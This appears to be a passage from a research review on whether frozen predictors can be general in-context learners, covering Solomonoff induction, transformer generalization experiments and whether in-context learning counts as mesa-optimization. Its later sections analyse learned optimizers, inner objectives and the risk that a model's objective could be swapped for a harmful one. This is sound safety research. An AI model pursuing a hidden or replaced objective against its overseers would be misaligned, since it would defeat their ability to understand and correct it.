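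### Solomonoff induction as the ideal

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that would meet all four criteria. It treats a sequence as the output of an unknown computer program and averages the predictions of every program that fits the symbols so far. This is the Bayesian argument from hidden sources with all programs as the sources and a prior that favours short ones. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give the probability that a sequence starts with $x$ as

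$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ is any output that begins with $x$. The predicted probability of the next symbol $a$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long, prints 01 four times and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025. If a 1 appears instead, it rules out the shorter program, and the learner then predicts from the longer one alone.

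The same arithmetic limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose a program of $N$ bits generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. The weights of all programs initially add up to at most 1. Whenever the learner assigns the higher probability to the wrong symbol, the programs that predicted that symbol drop out. They held at least half of the weight behind the two options, so each mistake at least halves the remaining weight. The true program never drops out and has a weight of $2^{-N}$, so the total can't fall below that. The learner therefore makes at most $N$ mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. For a random process, the expected squared errors of its predictions add up to at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the process.

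No real model can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and no procedure can tell in general whether a program that has printed nothing so far will run forever without printing or eventually print something that fits the data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Sterkenburg, which found that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal method's optimality properties.

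Every predictor that can be run on a computer fails on some sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor then gets every symbol wrong, although Solomonoff induction would eventually learn the sequence. For a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, this program would take about 112 billion bits, mostly to store the weights, so nobody is likely to come across the sequence by accident. The construction rules out a universal predictor of this kind, but it doesn't show how wide a range of realistic tasks a model can learn.

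Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of the guarantee an approximate predictor keeps. Let $w$ be the prior weight of a source and $\eta$ the predictor's expected excess loss in bits, totalled over a whole sequence. The predictor's total squared error on that source is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

An exact Bayesian predictor has only the first term, which grows slowly as a source becomes rarer. The second term grows much faster. If $w$ is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and the excess loss is only 0.01 bits, the first term is 20 and the second is more than 10,000.

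Their proof that the second term is unavoidable uses a predictor that is ideal except after one rare opening. Suppose this opening has probability $2^{-20}$ and the predictor guesses the next 10,000 binary symbols after it. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the expected excess loss is below 0.01 bits. On a source that always starts with this opening, however, the predictor guesses 10,000 times in a row. When Li and Teng average over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only proportional to $\eta$. A predictor with low training loss can thus perform well on average but very poorly on rare tasks. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such predictors, but it means that low loss alone can't establish general-purpose learning.

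If no task becomes more than $C$ times as common as it was in training, the error bound grows only with $\log C + C\eta$. Training on extra examples of rare but important tasks, including synthetic ones, should therefore help.

### Training on random programs

If Solomonoff induction is the best predictor of program outputs, a network trained on such outputs might learn to approximate it. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this with a programming language that has seven instructions and a single memory tape. They ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps, kept at most 256 symbols of output, and trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network to predict the next symbol.

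Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a baseline calculated from the lengths of the programs. The researchers call this baseline loose, so beating it doesn't show that a network came close to the ideal. The more relevant test was transfer to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, that these networks had not trained on. The transformers transferred the most, but their accuracy rose only slightly. LSTMs transferred best to data in which each symbol depends on the last few.

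The small gains may reflect the training data more than the method. A random program could in principle generate the works of Shakespeare, but it almost never does anything a person would find useful. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that language models have an advantage because they train on text that people wrote while pursuing human goals. They suggest that in-context learning could be a sign that language models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Their experiments don't test this, and the small amount of transfer gives little support for it.

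### From digits to clothing

Kirsch and colleagues found clearer evidence of learning that transfers. They created tasks from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels by a random matrix, which scrambled the images, and randomly reassigned the ten labels. The transformer saw a sequence of images with their labels and predicted the label of the next image. It couldn't rely on the digits' shapes, so it had to work out the labels from the examples.

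When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorized them and did not improve within a sequence. When trained on more, it improved within a sequence, but only on tasks it had seen in training, so it was identifying familiar tasks. With at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks, including ones made from other datasets. This resembles the task-diversity threshold in regression, though here the new tasks could come from different kinds of images.

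The table compares networks trained only on digits, after 99 examples of the new task. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The gradient descent column shows a network that updates its weights after each example.

| Test images | Gradient descent | LSTM, in context | Transformer, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 70.3% | 25.4% | 73.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 50.8% | 28.1% | 62.2% |
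| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 37.9% | 18.1% | 53.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.8% | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10.2% | 11.1% | 14.6% |

On every dataset, the transformer learned faster from 99 examples than gradient descent did. In a separate comparison, a transformer trained on digits did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing. Learning therefore transferred between datasets, but every task had ten classes and inputs of a fixed size. The transformer also scored low on photographs because its learning procedure assumes so little about the data. When the researchers first passed the images through a network trained on a large set of photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%. Prior knowledge speeds up learning when it suits the task, so a useful general learner needs it as well as a general learning procedure.

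Such a procedure can be hard to find through training. With many tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Using the same fixed labelling for part of every batch removed this plateau, and the network went smoothly from memorizing to learning. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language contains similar subtasks that are easy to memorize and that lead to more general learning. They did not train on text, so this is a guess.

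### Lines, waves and their sums

In other experiments, transformers failed on tasks that seem only slightly different from their training data. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers of the same size as Garg and colleagues' on mixtures of function families. One mixture combined linear functions with 20 nonzero weights and linear functions with only two. A network trained on both could identify the family from the examples, and it was almost as accurate on each family as a network trained on that family alone.

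Another network was trained on straight lines and cosine waves of a single variable. It predicted well on either, but its predictions became erratic when a function was the sum of a line and a wave. If one part dominated the sum, the network predicted as if the function belonged to the closest family it had learned, and did reasonably well. The researchers also varied the frequency of the waves. Frequencies averaged 1 in training, and only about 100 of a billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The networks handled moderately rare frequencies but failed at the extremes.

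The failure on sums is less surprising from a Bayesian viewpoint. The training data contained no sums, so training did not reward the network for handling them, and even the Bayes-optimal predictor for that data would give them a prior probability of zero. But sums are the kind of task that distinguishes a general-purpose learner from one that only selects among known families. A person who knows about lines and waves could fit the line, subtract it, and look for a wave in what remains. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data covers the space of functions than on any general ability of transformers.

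They caution that the result may not carry over to language. It is unclear what in text would correspond to a family of functions or a sum of two functions. They also tried to train a version that received numbers as tokens, as a language model does, but could not get its loss to fall much.

### When learning extends beyond the training tasks

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a space of tasks the training covered. Each task was a linear function with ten weights. The weight vectors all had length 1, so the tasks were points on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed direction, which form a cap on the sphere, and then tested them on tasks from the whole sphere.

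Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well within the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. The threshold stayed roughly the same for networks with 2, 3 or 10 layers and for problems with fewer dimensions, but noise raised it to about 135°. The researchers found similar transitions in a classification task and in small nonlinear networks, although the angle depended on how they drew the parameters.

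By a simple calculation, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions, so the networks had to generalize only to the remaining 6%. In three dimensions the cap covers 75%, which makes the generalization more impressive. The tasks left out are also as far as 60° from the nearest training tasks.

A perfect Bayesian learner for the cap would fail on these tasks, since it gives them zero probability. The transformers succeeded because they departed from the Bayesian learner for their training tasks, as Raventós and colleagues' networks did above the diversity threshold. Networks trained on small caps beat ordinary least squares when given few examples, because they used what their training tasks had in common. Those trained on large caps behaved more like least squares, which assumes nothing about the direction of the weights. The two forms of diversity also interact.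 Networks trained on too few tasks did badly outside the cap, however large it was, and sometimes inside it too.

Goddard and colleagues attribute the contrast with Yadlowsky's results to what changes between training and testing. In their experiment, every task is linear and only the weights differ, so one procedure for linear regression works for all of them. A sum of a line and a wave is a different kind of relation, and knowing how to fit each part doesn't provide a method for fitting the sum. But transformers can still fail when the type of relation stays the same. Goddard and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on linear functions whose weights were at right angles to all those in training.

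Breaking a new task into familiar steps may avoid this problem. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) starts from the same Bayesian difficulty, that a model can't select a task to which it gives zero probability. It shows that the model can still carry out such a task if a plan divides it into subtasks from the training data. The final error is bounded by the accumulated errors of the steps. One weak step can spoil the result, and so can small errors across many steps. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the plan succeeds 82% of the time, but at 95% per step it succeeds only 36% of the time.

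This could apply to the sum of a line and a wave, since a model that can write down intermediate results could alternate between fitting the line and fitting the wave. But the theory assumes the plan is given. Finding the right way to divide up a new kind of problem is often the hard part, and a learner that needs someone else to do this has not fully learned the task.

Tong and colleagues also consider unfamiliar instructions for familiar tasks. For example, a user of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply" to a model that has mainly learned the sense of "undo". In their analysis, a single unfamiliar instruction misleads the model by a fixed amount, while each demonstration adds evidence about the task, so enough demonstrations can correct the error. If every demonstration has a different unfamiliar instruction, the errors can add up too, and more demonstrations may not help. A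 model can therefore overcome unfamiliar wording more easily than an unfamiliar task, provided the wording is consistent.

### More examples and larger memories

Gradient descent can keep improving a model as long as there is new data, but in-context learners often stop improving near the lengths they saw in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols in which each symbol depended on a varying number of earlier ones. Their largest transformer matched the optimal predictor at this length. The transformers failed at 1,024 symbols, while LSTMs continued to do well. A transformer may therefore learn to use 256 symbols of evidence without learning a procedure that works for any amount.

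Improvement can also slow within the trained length. In Goddard and colleagues' noise-free tasks, least squares finds the ten weights exactly from ten examples. Their networks came close, but small errors remained even with more examples. These errors don't matter for many purposes, but they show that the networks had learned a good approximation to least squares rather than the exact method.

Memory is another limit. A learner must store what it has learned from its examples until it makes the next prediction. Gradient descent stores this in the weights. An LSTM learning in context has only its fixed-size hidden state, while a transformer keeps keys and values for every token in its context. A transformer with 32 layers, and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, stores another 262,144 numbers for every new token. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the size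 of this memory predicted in-context learning better than the number of weights did. That helps explain the LSTM's low scores on the image tasks.

Evidence on whether language models keep improving comes from longer prompts and from regression. Vacareanu and colleagues reported in 2024 that pretrained language models can do numerical regression from input-output pairs written in a prompt. This in-context learning is emergent, so the result is more relevant to the question than results from small transformers trained on regression. But the web contains tables, statistics exercises and code for fitting curves, so a model may solve a standard regression problem partly by learning from the examples and partly by recognizing a familiar kind of problem.

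### Images and sound as sequences

A predictor can work on any data that comes as a sequence of symbols, and compression can measure how well it predicts. If a model gives probability $p$ to the symbol that comes next, arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions produce smaller files. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used this connection to show that a language model trained on text could also compress images and audio.

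The model's weights contained little about pixels or sound waves, so it must have learned many of the regularities from the context. This is evidence that in-context learning isn't limited to text. How much the model learned is harder to judge, because a simple rule can save a lot of space. A grey pixel with 256 possible values takes 8 bits if all values are equally likely. If each pixel is nearly always among the 16 values around the previous one, a predictor that spreads nearly all its probability evenly over those values needs only about 4 bits per pixel, which roughly halves the file. The model may already have learned from lists of numbers in its training text that successive values tend to be close.

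Strong compression of images therefore doesn't require the model to discover objects or shapes. A harder test would use data that follow an unfamiliar rule, where copying or staying close to the last value doesn't help, and check whether compression improves along the sequence. The test would also have to exclude the model's size, because a language model takes up far more space than most files it could compress. The result would measure how well the model predicts, not whether it is a practical compressor.

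### Learning that lasts

An in-context learner can accumulate only as much information as fits in its context. Kirsch and colleagues noted in 2022 that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of inputs before they produce a final model, and that doing the same in context would require advances in context length. Standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length. Going from 10,000 tokens to a million multiplies it by about 10,000.

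A transformer also applies a fixed number of layers to each token, however hard the next one is to predict, while gradient descent can go over difficult examples many times. Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that imitating a program that runs for 1,000 steps could require about 1,000 layers if the network has to follow it step by step. Shortcuts sometimes exist. For finite automata, which have a limited number of internal states, the necessary depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A model can also do more steps in sequence by writing out its reasoning, since each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. But this uses up context, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

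Even a long context eventually ends, and the model then has to relearn everything it learned there. Behrouz and colleagues argue that existing workarounds need a lot of compute, depend on external components, generalize poorly or cause catastrophic forgetting.

If the main obstacle is context length, longer contexts might make weight updates unnecessary. A model could keep every document and correction from a long project in its context, and software could save notes from one session and insert them into the next. The original information would stay available, and later learning couldn't overwrite it. The argument is strongest for facts and instructions. A client's preferences fit into a short note, but a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn is much harder to write down. The model would have to process those examples again each time it needed the skill, or store their activations.

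As a remedy, "Nested Learning" proposes giving a model memories that change at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to recent input but hold it only briefly, while the slow parts keep knowledge for longer. Because the parts are connected, the model can partly recover what one of them has forgotten. Behrouz and colleagues built a model called HOPE, which combines this memory with a module that learns its own update rule. They describe its results as promising in tests of learning new languages, adding new classes to a classifier and answering questions about new documents.

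Parts of HOPE keep changing after training, so results from it would not settle whether a frozen predictor can be a general-purpose learner. If this kind of model accumulated skills much better than a frozen model with an equally long context, that would be good evidence that context alone is not enough. A fair comparison would give both models the same experience, remove the original examples, and later test what they had learned and whether either had lost older abilities.

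### Unfamiliar environments

Recent models have quickly become better at learning in unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability, and people can solve all of its environments. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

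These scores are strong evidence that current AI systems can learn in at least some unfamiliar environments, which experiments with small transformers could not have established. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, so performance also depends heavily on how the context is handled. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, because the standard harness doesn't favour any one developer.

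But the result can't be credited to next-token prediction alone. Developers also train such models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success on a task. Practice in many interactive tasks could directly teach a model to explore a new environment and learn from its mistakes, much as training on many tasks taught Kirsch and colleagues' transformer to learn from labelled images. To find out what prediction contributes, researchers would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness and amount of computation.

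## Whether in-context learning counts as learned optimization

Whether in-context learning counts as learned optimization depends on the definition of optimization. Some small transformers trained on regression are mesa-optimizers if gradient steps inside the forward pass are enough, but not if an optimizer must also be able to take on a different objective. Under the stricter definition, the closest case is a language model whose user tells it what to maximize, but much of that optimization happens outside the model.

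### The 2019 definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term "mesa-optimization", using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and if it represents that function explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. If the model it produces is also an optimizer, gradient descent is the base optimizer and the model is a mesa-optimizer. The definition contains three tests:

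1. **Search.** The model looks through possible answers and favours those that score better.
2. **Explicit objective.** The model contains a representation of what it is scoring them on.
3. **Origin in training.** The base optimizer found this procedure, and no programmer built it in.

The first two tests concern a system's internal structure, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system passes them. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training gives an image classifier a low error rate, but the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself.

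Hubinger defended this choice in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour, so a behavioural definition might be easier to use. Hubinger replied that a model that searches and a model that uses a collection of heuristics can behave identically in training and then generalize very differently. Which model training produces depends on the training process's bias toward certain internal structures, such as simpler ones.

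The origin test is strict because Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization. A mesa-optimizer optimizes because this helps with some other task, whereas in meta-optimization the training task is itself to optimize. Networks trained directly on regression from demonstrations are arguably products of meta-optimization, since their outer loss rewards them for fitting new data. Hubinger and colleagues count such networks as learned optimizers, but not the kind they are concerned with. A language model that came to optimize because this helped it predict ordinary text would be a clearer case of mesa-optimization.

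They also offer a simple model of when training should produce mesa-optimizers. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose that the training environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy, and that the base optimizer can supply $P$ bits in total. Producing a model that does $x$ bits of optimization by itself costs $f(x)$ bits, and the rest goes into tuning the model for the $N$ situations. The optimization applied to each situation is then

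$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For example, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 10 situations, the best value of $x$ is 5, and training supplies 97.5 of the 102.5 bits for each situation. With 50 situations, the best value is 25, and training supplies only 7.5 of the 32.5 bits. Diverse environments should therefore favour models that do more of the optimization themselves.

The experiments on task diversity fit this prediction, since transformers stopped relying on their training tasks once they were trained on enough different ones. But a model can adapt to each new task without searching. It might only apply a formula to the examples, in which case it would not meet the search test.

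### Recurrent networks that learn to learn

A 2020 dispute centered on this difference between adapting and searching. Two years earlier, Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind had published experiments with recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning on series of related tasks. In one experiment, the network repeatedly chose between two options and had to discover their payoffs. The networks kept improving on new tasks after the researchers froze their weights, so this learning had to happen in the activations. When the payoffs alternated between stable and volatile periods, the networks learned faster in the volatile ones, as people do. Botvinick described the result as a second learning algorithm emerging from the first.

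Adam Scholl summarized this work on an online forum for AI safety research and called it a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. He took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers. The DeepMind group's account encouraged this reading, because the group held that three common conditions are enough: the network has a memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the tasks form a related series.

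Rohin Shah replied that the result follows from basic theory. When an agent can't see everything relevant to its choice (partial observability), the best action depends on what it has already seen, so any good policy must use its history. For example, a player who doesn't know which option gives more reward should try them out and then settle on one, and a training algorithm that finds a good policy will find one that does this. Shah concluded that the experiments gave almost no evidence about whether the weights encoded a search. Hubinger also thought they revealed little about the networks' internal structure.

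A small example supports Shah's point. Suppose one of two slot machines, A and B, pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the player doesn't know which is which. The player can follow the best policy by tracking only one number, which starts at zero. It goes up by 1 whenever A pays or B fails, and down by 1 whenever A fails or B pays. The player chooses A if the number is positive, B if it is negative, and either if it is zero. The chance of a payout is 50% on the first play, 82% on the second and about 88% on the fourth. The rule never changes and the player never compares plans, but the results improve just as they would for a learner.

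Shah's argument shows that the behaviour is weak evidence for search, but not that the networks didn't search. Scholl pointed to a related experiment in which a recurrent network learned to find its way out of mazes. He found it hard to imagine a network doing this quickly and reliably without something that deserves to be called search. That intuition is reasonable for mazes, which have many possible routes, but weaker for slot machines. Others noted signs that such networks track the quantities a Bayes-optimal player would need, but the single number in the example is such a quantity, and tracking it doesn't require search.

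### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) had already proposed a distinction that helps with such cases, between systems that examine many options and select one and systems that steer toward a goal as they go, without a chance to try again. A thermostat is a controller. A guided missile is also a controller, even if it uses a simple model of the world to track its target, because it probably calculates its course from formulas. By the 2019 definition, the missile would have no objective of its own. A chess program is a controller too, since it can't take back a move during a game, but it chooses each move by selection.

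In the 2020 discussion, Demski applied this distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher examines options internally, while a mesa-controller steers toward a goal without doing so. The DeepMind networks could be mesa-controllers, in which case they would fail the search test but still pursue a goal effectively. Demski thought a controller that learns would be more concerning than a thermostat because it can behave in new ways in new situations.

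He also asked why people saw a mesa-optimizer in these networks but not in GPT-3, which likewise improved at tasks with its weights frozen. He considered it irrelevant that text prediction sounds more harmless than reinforcement learning. A better reason is that a very good predictor can look like a learner. Suppose a model has learned that a long run of rainy days makes another one more likely. Its forecasts of rain will improve as a wet spell continues, as if it were learning to predict rain. If the weather follows more and more varied patterns, the model that predicts it best will gradually come to resemble a general learning algorithm. Demski saw no sharp line between such a predictor and a learner, though he thought that at some point training might find a general procedure more easily than it could store every pattern.

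### The dispute over gradient descent

The experiments by von Oswald and colleagues gave better evidence than the recurrent networks did, because the experiments matched the weights of a single attention layer to a step of gradient descent. In a 2022 forum post about them, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, Lawrence Chan wrote that some forms of mesa-optimization seem to work through something like gradient descent.

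The case for this view is that gradient descent is an optimizer when engineers use it to train a network, so it should also be one when it runs inside the network. In these experiments, it lowers a known loss on the examples in the context, and the weights that implement it are learned in training. It doesn't matter that the network has no plans or ambitions, because ordinary gradient descent has none either.

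The blogger nostalgebraist disagreed in a comment quoted in the same post, distinguishing programs that can differentiate any function from programs that compute one particular function that happens to be a derivative. A program that doubles its input is the second kind. It computes $2x$, the derivative of $x^2$, but nothing in it refers to $x^2$ and it can't be switched to differentiate another function. The transformers, similarly, contain the update for squared error but no general method for taking gradients, so they can't be given a different loss. According to nostalgebraist, calling such a system an optimizer is "vacuous", because for any program one can invent a function that the program maximizes by doing what it does.

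The difference between losses can be large. Take three examples that all have an input of 1 and have outputs of 1, 1 and 10. The constant that minimizes squared error is their mean, 4, while the one that minimizes absolute error is their median, 1. If an example has error $e$ and input $x$, its contribution to a gradient step is

$$e\,x \;\text{ for squared error}, \qquad \mathrm{sign}(e)\,x \;\text{ for absolute error},$$

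where $\mathrm{sign}(e)$ is 1 for positive errors and −1 for negative ones. A linear attention layer trained on squared error moves toward 4, and no instruction in the prompt can send it toward 1 instead. Even new weights wouldn't make the layer compute the other update exactly, because it can only multiply and add.

Nostalgebraist is right that an objective made up to fit a system's behaviour explains nothing. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The loss that Dherin and colleagues derived from a transformer's own weight changes has the same problem. Squared error avoids it because von Oswald and colleagues specified it in advance, it applies to every prompt, and their deeper networks lower it further with each layer. A least-squares routine in a statistics package also has its loss built in,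 and calling it an optimizer is still informative.

The objection is more convincing as a claim about the explicit-objective test. The network computes errors, or just an update that depends on them, but it has no separate representation of the loss that one could identify or replace. Nostalgebraist accepts that the transformers implement gradient descent on squared error, as long as this phrase means a single fixed procedure. The 2019 definition doesn't specify whether a fixed procedure can represent its objective explicitly.

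A circuit with one built-in loss could explain in-context learning in language models if the inner objective is always the same, perhaps the model's own prediction loss, but not if the model works out an objective from the context. A sceptical post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, similarly asks how GPT would determine the loss from a prompt in natural language. None of the experiments with pretrained models has identified an inner loss, so they don't answer this question.

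### How much retargeting is enough

Chan agreed that it makes sense to define an optimizer as a search process that can be retargeted to pursue a different objective, but he asked how retargetable it must be. Suppose a transformer could switch between gradient descent on absolute error, squared error and the largest single error, depending on its prompt. Chan asked whether that would be enough, and whether it would be enough if the prompt had no effect but someone could make the switch by changing one parameter inside the network. He also asked how much of the circuit they could change before it became a different circuit. He suspected that there might be no clear cutoff, as with other terms in the field such as "agent".

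The number of losses probably matters less than how the switch works. A network could hold three separate circuits and a selector, in which case it would be no better at a fourth loss than a network with one. A more flexible network could read a number $p$ from the context and use it to set the loss to $|e|^p/p$. Each example's contribution to the gradient step would then be

$$|e|^{p-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(e)\,x,$$

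which gives the update for absolute error at $p = 1$ and for squared error at $p = 2$. Researchers could tell the two designs apart by training a network on some values of $p$ and testing it on values in between. Success there would show that the objective is an input to the procedure, at least within this family of losses.

Ordinary prediction training could also produce a limited form of retargeting. If some training sequences have normally distributed noise and others have many more outliers, the best predictor should lean toward minimizing squared error in the first kind and something closer to absolute error in the second. It can infer the type of noise from the examples. The model's inner objective would then depend on the context, even though nobody specified which loss to use.

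### From lookup tables to prompted language models

The table applies the three tests and retargetability to eight cases. Its entries for the gradient methods refer to small networks trained on regression or dynamical systems, because researchers haven't shown that pretrained language models use these methods.

| Case | Search | Explicit objective | Origin in training | Retargetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
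| Lookup table | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coin-counting rule | No | No | Yes | No |
| Induction head | Only among earlier tokens | Only a matching score | Yes | Only to a different token |
| Closed-form ridge regression | No | No | Matching behaviour only | Only the penalty |
| One gradient step | Barely | Only through its gradient | Yes | No |
| Many layers of gradient steps | Yes, step by step | Errors, but no separate loss | Yes | No |
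| Mesa-layer | No, solves directly | In the designers' formula | Mostly no | No |
| Language model prompted over repeated trials | Yes, across trials | Yes, in the prompt | Partly | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues state that a model that learns the right output for every input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer. Such a model can still appear to learn from its context. For example, a lookup table that predicts each of 20 coin flips from the flips before it needs 1,048,575 entries, one for every possible history. If training fills them in correctly, the table gives the same predictions as the counting rule, which puts the probability of heads at $(h+1)/(t+2)$ after $h$ heads in $t$ flips. The table has no entries for predicting a 21st flip, so it fails only at that point.

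The counting rule poses a different problem, because a form of gradient descent makes exactly the same predictions. Under a lenient reading of the 2019 definition, a network that takes the gradient steps is optimizing but one that counts isn't, even though they generalize identically. Hubinger's reason for looking inside a model, that search and heuristics generalize differently, therefore doesn't apply here.

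Read literally, the definition may even include an induction head, which searches the earlier tokens for a match, but the head scores those tokens by their resemblance to the current token, not by the quality of the prediction. If that score counted as an objective, nearly every attention head would be an optimizer, and the term would no longer distinguish anything interesting.

Closed-form ridge regression finds the best answer without searching for it. Its formula gives the weights with the lowest penalized error in one calculation, without trying any others. Gradient descent tries a series of weights and may stop short of the best ones, yet it is the method that counts as an optimizer under the search test. Because the test defines optimization by internal structure, failing it is no sign of a weak learner. Raventós and colleagues' networks nearly matched ridge regression on new tasks,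 but researchers would have to trace the networks' calculations to know whether any search took place.

A single gradient step from zero is a borderline case. It makes one change in a good direction without evaluating the result, and the same calculation can be described as an average of the outputs weighted by similarity. It passes the origin test because Ahn and colleagues proved that the best weights for a linear attention layer implement a step of this kind, and von Oswald and colleagues gave evidence that training can find such weights. The case for calling the process search is much stronger with several layers, because each step depends on the errors left by the previous one. These networks come closest to meeting the 2019 definition, though the task they were trained on was itself to fit data.

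Despite its name, the mesa-layer is not a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, because its designers chose the least-squares problem and the method for solving it. Training does determine the layer's keys and values, and so what the problem is about. Hubinger and colleagues treat similar systems as optimizers by design, such as a planning network whose programmers built gradient descent into it. They also suggest that built-in optimization might reduce the benefit of learning to optimize, because the model would have less need for a procedure of its own.

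### Language models as prompted optimizers

All the cases so far have a fixed objective or none, but in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang and colleagues gave a language model its objective in the prompt. The prompt described a problem in ordinary words and listed earlier solutions with their scores. The model proposed new solutions, a separate program scored them, and the better ones joined the list for the next round. They used this method for linear regression, finding short routes between cities, and writing prompts for reasoning tasks, where the model's prompts outperformed prompts written by people.

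This process can be retargeted, because a different scoring program or a new description changes its objective without changing the weights. It also searches, since it tries many candidates and keeps the good ones. But much of the optimization takes place outside the model, in a loop that engineers wrote and a program that scores the solutions and selects which to keep. Suppose the list shows that 2 scored 10, 3 scored 15 and 4 scored 18. A model that continues the pattern will propose 5. If 5 scores only 17, the program adds this result to the list, and the next proposal may be 4.5. The system as a whole has then searched for the best number, even though the model has only made sensible guesses about how the list might continue.

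How well OPRO works still depends on the model. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) reported that the method had limited success with smaller models, such as those with 7 billion parameters. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models similarly propose changes to computer programs, and automated evaluators score the results. Better proposals can eliminate many rounds of search in such systems, but the search and the objective remain partly outside the model.

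A model could also run the whole search in its own output by writing several candidates, judging them against the instructions in its context and choosing the best. This would pass the search and explicit-objective tests. The origin test would be harder to apply, because training gave the model the ability to pursue stated objectives but the user supplied the particular objective. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-objective as one that the base optimizer found, so an objective that a user types into a prompt doesn't fit the definition well.

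The forum post *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* separates models that search internally from the broader class of models that achieve goals in the world, by search or other means. It was partly a response to uncertainty about whether GPT counts as a mesa-optimizer when it simulates an agent. On this view, a language model playing a determined negotiator might achieve goals without any internal search. Such a model is close to Demski's idea of a mesa-controller.

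### Which definition gives which verdict

The definitions in this debate lead to different verdicts on the same eight cases:

| Definition of a learned optimizer | Cases that qualify |
|---|---|
| Improves with its weights frozen | Potentially all eight, including a large enough lookup table |
| The 2019 definition, if gradient steps count as search with an explicit objective | Many layers of gradient steps, and arguably a single step |
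| The 2019 definition, if the model must represent its objective separately | None clearly, though a language model that judges its own candidates comes close |
| A search process that can be retargeted | The prompted language model together with its loop |

The behavioural definition is too broad because it covers both lookup tables and search. The lenient reading of the 2019 definition is the most natural one for the regression networks, because Hubinger and colleagues use gradient descent as an example of an optimizer. Under that reading, training has produced learned optimizers in small transformers. It is not known whether it has also done so in pretrained language models, because their in-context learning might use any of the methods in the table, or a mixture.

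Retargetability is a better standard for judging whether a model's objective can be changed on its own. If a model keeps its objective separate from its search, researchers might be able to find the objective, read it and replace it. Such a model could also quickly become dangerous if something replaced a harmless objective with a harmful one. If the loss is built into the circuit, there is no separate objective to find, and changing the objective means rebuilding the circuit. The regression networks have a built-in loss, so citing them as evidence that language models contain editable objectives would be misleading.

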